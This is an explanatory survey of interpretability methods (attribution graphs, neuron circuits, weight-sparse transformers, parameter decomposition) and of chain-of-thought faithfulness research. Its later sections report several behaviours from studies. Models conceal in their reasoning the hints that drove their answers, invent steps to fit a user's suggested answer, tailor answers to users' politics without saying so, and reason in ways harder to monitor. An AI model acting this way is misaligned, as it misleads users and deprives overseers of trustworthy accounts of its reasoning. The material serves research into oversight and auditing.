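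1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital activate features that promote "Austin".

The researchers conclude that the model takes both steps, although they also found a shortcut that works alongside them.

They tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

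In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing almost any important feature could have made "Austin" less likely, but with the swap the researchers could predict the specific new answer.

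These tests are still coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often far beyond their normal values, and choose the layers where the change has the greatest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also switched off single features and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect in the original model. When they disturbed the corrected version and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. Individual links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains of links.

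### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The largest gap in these graphs is attention. They copy the attention patterns, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it chose B. The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

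The same gap would matter to a lender. If a language model refused a loan after reading the applicant's address, a graph could show information flowing from the address to "refused", but not why the model used the address instead of the applicant's income.

The errors can also hide how the model reached its output. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, which have no readable meaning and no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

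A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, the model has features that make it decline to answer, and a famous name in the prompt suppresses them. Explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what suppressed those features. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones.

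Finally, features are often narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. A feature labeled "say 'during'" would therefore have explained only some of these answers.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes attribution graphs for popular open models, so other researchers can now try the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since presented replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

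### Circuits made of the original neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of computing power to train and introduces errors of its own. Ameisen and colleagues judged this worthwhile because transcoder features did much better than neurons on their measures. But they chose which neurons to include by how strongly each one fired. Arora and colleagues object that this left out the obvious comparison of running the same tracing method on neurons.

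They made this comparison with sparse autoencoders using Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The model had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject, sometimes with a distracting noun between the two, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they estimated every neuron's effect from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and scored the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

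Two changes made circuits of neurons about as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. The researchers used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had often used the output of a whole block, where the contributions of thousands of neurons are already mixed together. The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. About a hundred neurons are enough to control the verb, but nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness took about 200.

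The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%. A person could read through a list of 200 neurons, but a diagram with 100,000 arrows would be too large to follow.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. For the same kind of question, their program found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a different model and a transcoder: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital, and saying "Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. In a set of 50 such questions, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases by adjusting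 a single neuron.

Agreement between two models and two methods makes the Dallas–Texas–Austin account more credible. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found, and left 234 others out of the diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a network with few connections

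Developers can train a network to be easier to trace, rather than trying to untangle an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI paper from November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be 0. After each training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

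A weight of 0 is a missing connection, so each neuron in these models has only a few input and output connections. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, skips most of its weights for each token, but hardly any of its weights are 0.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. At the same task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

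The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two neurons in an early layer process it. One produces a signal that a quotation has begun. The other produces a signal for the type of mark, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal from there to the current position, where a positive value promotes a double closing mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

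This circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Some of the nodes had the same meaning in all the code the researchers checked, but others also responded to something else.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. A high average indicates a list within a list. From this, the researchers predicted two mistakes. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average enough that the model closes it with only one. Both predictions were correct, even for the complete model. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs the researchers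 had not used to find it.

The main disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. The researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, along with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect, and the researchers describe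 both results as preliminary.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary network and tries to divide its existing weights into parts, each of which matters for only some inputs. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025, and a more scalable version followed that June. The current methods write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

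W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each component reads one pattern from the input, which v defines, and writes one pattern to the output, which u defines.

The original lending network, with its over-4 and over-5 neurons, shows why components can be more useful than single weights. Removing the savings weight from only one of the neurons changes A's output. But if we treat the two savings weights as one component, which reads S and writes it to both neurons, we can remove any fraction of it and A's output stays at 1. The component is therefore irrelevant to A's output, even though each weight matters on its own. For B, who lacks only a steady income, the component is essential.

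Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for a good decomposition:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few components as possible are important for each input.
- The output stays the same if we remove any combination of the unimportant components, completely or partly.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

If there is one such component for each fact, the important components for A could be those for N and I, or those for N, S and G. These are A's two sufficient reasons. The requirement about removing any combination applies the definition of a sufficient reason to weights, since the important components must fix the output whatever happens to the others.

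A program can't try every combination in a real network. The training therefore removes random combinations and also uses an adversary, a search for the combination that changes the output most. The total to minimise is

β₁ × (change in output under adversarial removal) + β₂ × (change under random removal) + β₃ × (number of important components) + β₄ × (penalty for components that are important too often) + β₅ × (size of the remainder)

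The β values set the weight of each term. A separate network learns to estimate which components are important for each token.

Earlier versions of the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, even when those mechanisms didn't correspond to single neurons or layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers. It decomposed a toy model of induction, in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what came next. It also found some interpretable components in GPT-2 small.

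Bushnaq and colleagues went on to decompose all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition uses nearly 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 are important for each token. When the researchers kept only the important components, the model's predictions were only as good as the original's had been after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they treated the rest.

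### Six components or 150?

One of their examples is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of components that still predicted "her" with everything else removed, and found a set of six. Four of them carry information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%.

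The six components can produce the right word on their own, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Further components must do this in the full model. When the adversary could put back some of the other components, it found a combination that pushed the probability of the right word below 0.05%.

When the researchers required the set to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 components. The adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%, so the set is probably still incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which usually tests a circuit by removing everything else at once.

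This is a serious criticism, but resistance to every adversary may be too strict a requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an adversary can combine tiny, random effects from many unused components into a large effect that would never occur in practice. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough. On ordinary text, their decomposition withstood a brief adversarial search fairly well but failed badly against longer ones.

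*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to much larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. It evaluates the method on only one weight matrix in each of three models, although it also decomposes weights at several layers to trace a well-known circuit. The components have to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the model's final output, which makes training easier. Each component also shares its on–off switch with a learned feature, which makes the component easier to interpret.

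To compare methods, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded for 62% of their components and 20% of those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. They left out the requirement that other components be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components are easier to read, but their method offers less assurance that the remaining components don't matter.

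### How a circuit compares with a path through a tree

The table sets some of these results beside a path in a balanced tree with a million leaves.

| Explanation | Length | What the parts are | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 20 questions | input features | every case in the leaf |
| Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | 27 to 236 nodes for one prompt | labelled features and unreadable errors | one prompt |
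| Neuron circuit (Arora and colleagues) | about 200 neurons | neurons with automatic descriptions | sentences of one type |
| Weight-sparse circuit (Gao and colleagues) | 12 nodes and 9 connections | neurons and channels named by hand | one coding task |
| Weight components (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 150 components | components with automatic labels | one word in one sentence |

The circuit for quotation marks is the only one as short as a typical decision tree path, and it comes from a model that developers would hardly use in practice. It also computes more than a path does, because the network has to determine the type of the last opening quotation mark from the text. A tree that received this type as an input feature could choose the closing mark with a single split.

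The names in a tree are also more reliable. If its features have clear labels, a question such as "Is the income above $40,000?" states exactly what the tree checks. In an attribution graph, a label such as "Texas" is somebody's summary of the texts that activate a feature, and it may be too broad or miss a second meaning. For the same reason, a person can apply a tree path to a new applicant by hand, but applying an attribution graph to a new prompt requires running the model again and checking which features are active.

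Some circuits do apply to new inputs. The six components for the princess also predicted "her" when the sentence began with "The lady". Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on lists they had not yet tried. But these tests cover only particular inputs, whereas a tree path guarantees the output for every case that satisfies its conditions.

For a tree, a program can also prove in a single pass that nothing else affected the output. Nobody has a comparable proof for a circuit in a large language model. Mean ablation tests the circuit with the rest of the network in one state, and an adversarial search tests it with the rest in many states, but neither can rule out that an untested state would change the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test even for their small circuits.

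Unlike paths, circuits can reveal intermediate conclusions. The prompt about Dallas doesn't mention Texas, but researchers could find "Texas" inside the model and replace it with "California". An auditor of a language model that handles mortgage applications could likewise look for a feature such as "poor neighbourhood" between the address and the refusal. If replacing it with "wealthy neighbourhood" turned the refusal into an approval, the auditor would have found one way the address affects decisions. Even if the refusal stood, the address could have affected it through an attention pattern, an error node or a feature the auditor had missed.

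## Whether a language model's own account gives its reasons

People can ask a language model, unlike a decision tree, why it gave an answer. The reply is usually fluent, but it may be baseless, like the references to credit history in the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

Researchers often assume that a model's account of its reasoning is accurate. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at how papers present "chain of thought" (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Of 42 papers on medical AI, 16 treated CoT as a way to make models interpretable.

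### Explanations written after the answer

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The network writes the explanation in further runs, and training on human text has mostly taught the network what explanations usually look like.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph shows two paths working in parallel. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

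That is how schools teach addition, so the explanation is plausible, but the graph has no step for carrying. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so this alone doesn't prove the explanation wrong. But research on other models also points to methods that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using numbers arranged in circles, for instance to work out which month comes six months after August.

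The false explanation does no harm here because the sum is right. But Claude cited carrying because explanations of addition usually mention it. A model that refused a loan because of the applicant's address could likewise cite income afterwards, because explanations of loan refusals usually mention income.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, and this text can be part of the computation. In an ordinary transformer, the calculation for each token passes through the layers once, from first to last. Earlier layers cannot use a result from a later layer unless the model writes it down as text, which then becomes input and passes through all the layers again. Writing therefore lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than it has layers.

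Suppose a language model applies the toy lending rule by adding up points. For applicant B, who has a clean record, savings and a guarantor, it writes "3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is enough" and then "approved". If the decision depends on the written total, changing the text to "3 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is too few" should change the decision to "refused". If the model still approves B, it must have reached the decision in some other way.

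Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task.

A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, with a suggestion from the user that the final answer was 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to fit it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph shows that the model did take the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion didn't change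 the result.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

Most tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the addition appears in the model's stated reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, describes their design. They built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

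In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested reasoning models with six kinds of hints. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the model, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward the use of hints, the models used them more, but their reasoning acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time.

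Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often. The table leaves out one hint, a change in the order of the options, which rarely affected the answer.

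| What the hint claims | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The figures depend heavily on the judging method. Young also used a method that first searches the reasoning for keywords and asks a panel of language models only about unclear cases. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because it counts any mention of a professor, even if the reasoning doesn't rely on one. Young's main figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen's team. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and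 a broader definition of acknowledgment. A single percentage therefore shows little about how far to trust a particular model.

Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer to the user did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it. The makers of most leading commercial models show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning itself.

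Models also contradict themselves without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The paper interprets this as a bias towards one answer, which the model then justifies.

### Hints that arrive through emails and tools

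Models now often work as agents that look up information themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions with two opposing sides. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers added evidence of the user's political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model appeared to have called. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

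They then took the answers that matched the user's view and measured how often the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the evidence of the user's view came through a tool rather than in the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the view from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring for seven models but widened it for four.

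However, some of the matches may be coincidences, because each question had only two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's view, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without the evidence. But if models ignored more of the information that came through tools, a larger share of the matches in those cases would be coincidences. There would then be no tailoring to mention, and its absence from the reasoning would be accurate.

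The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether answers were tailored to the user's view. Given one answer that followed the user's view and one that didn't, it rated the first as more tailored about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most two percentage points, with no detectable improvement when the evidence had come through a tool.

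### When the answer needs the written steps

On easy questions, a model may settle on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recalling facts, the probes could predict the answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions the reduction was only up to 30%, so more of the written reasoning was needed.

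Hints can also make the written reasoning less important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted how many written steps affected the answer. Adding a hint drastically reduced this number, but the reasoning contained about as many steps as before, so a reader could not tell from its length that most of it no longer affected the answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes the best case for written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that most planted hints are trivial. A network can process "the correct answer is A" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, with clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and one says that adding 4 to the solution gives the answer.

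Some clues were too hard for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three plausible exceptions to what it calls "relaxed" faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to show the main steps or mention the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The text meets the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is invented. The models didn't reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were hard.

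METR also had a language model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them write about the clues more often.

These results are reassuring about complicated plans, METR's main concern, but less so about lending, because a network can connect an address with a refusal without written steps. An auditor therefore can't expect the connection to appear in the text.

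Developers may also build models that need to write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth" in part of its architecture, so some of its reasoning steps stay unwritten. This design can run the calculation through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of Astra's hidden computation is not much greater than GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing, which would let outsiders compare such claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, however, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

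### Reports on internal activity

A model could also give a true account of internal activity that it didn't write down at the time, because later tokens can draw on the network's earlier activity. Researchers test this with concept injection, in which they add the pattern of activity that represents some concept to the network while it runs, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Since they know what they added, they can check the reply.

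*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such tests that current models can accurately answer questions about their own internal states in some circumstances. The ability is limited, and the paper notes that concept injection creates a situation that does not occur in training or normal use.

An injected concept might make related words more likely, so that the model names it without detecting anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) therefore injected the concept only during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking. The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so any success above chance had to come from the network's stored activity. Under some prompts, the replies carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one.

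*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It would change if that state changed.
- The model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, and doesn't just put the state's content into words.

Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers does not meet the correctness condition. In the paper's own injection experiments, the researchers found internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model says it occurred.

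But detecting an injected concept is much easier than explaining a decision. To explain a refusal, a model would have to report which of many influences mattered and what would have happened without them, and none of these experiments tests whether models can do that.

### Written reasons and the tree's path

The path an input takes through a decision tree is both the computation and an account of it, and following that path always gives the tree's output. A language model's chain of thought may not match its computation. It may include steps that don't affect the answer and leave out something that does, such as an address in the input.

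A language model's explanation can still be more useful than a path. It can leave out unnecessary conditions, such as "no steady income" on B's path. The model could also answer B's follow-up questions, such as whether the loan would still be possible without a guarantor. The lender can check the reply by removing the guarantor from the application and running the model again.

Lenders can also combine a language model with a decision tree. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Similarly, a language model could read an application and fill in the four facts of the toy rule, and a tree could make the decision. The tree's path would faithfully show how those facts led to the decision, but not how the model arrived at them.
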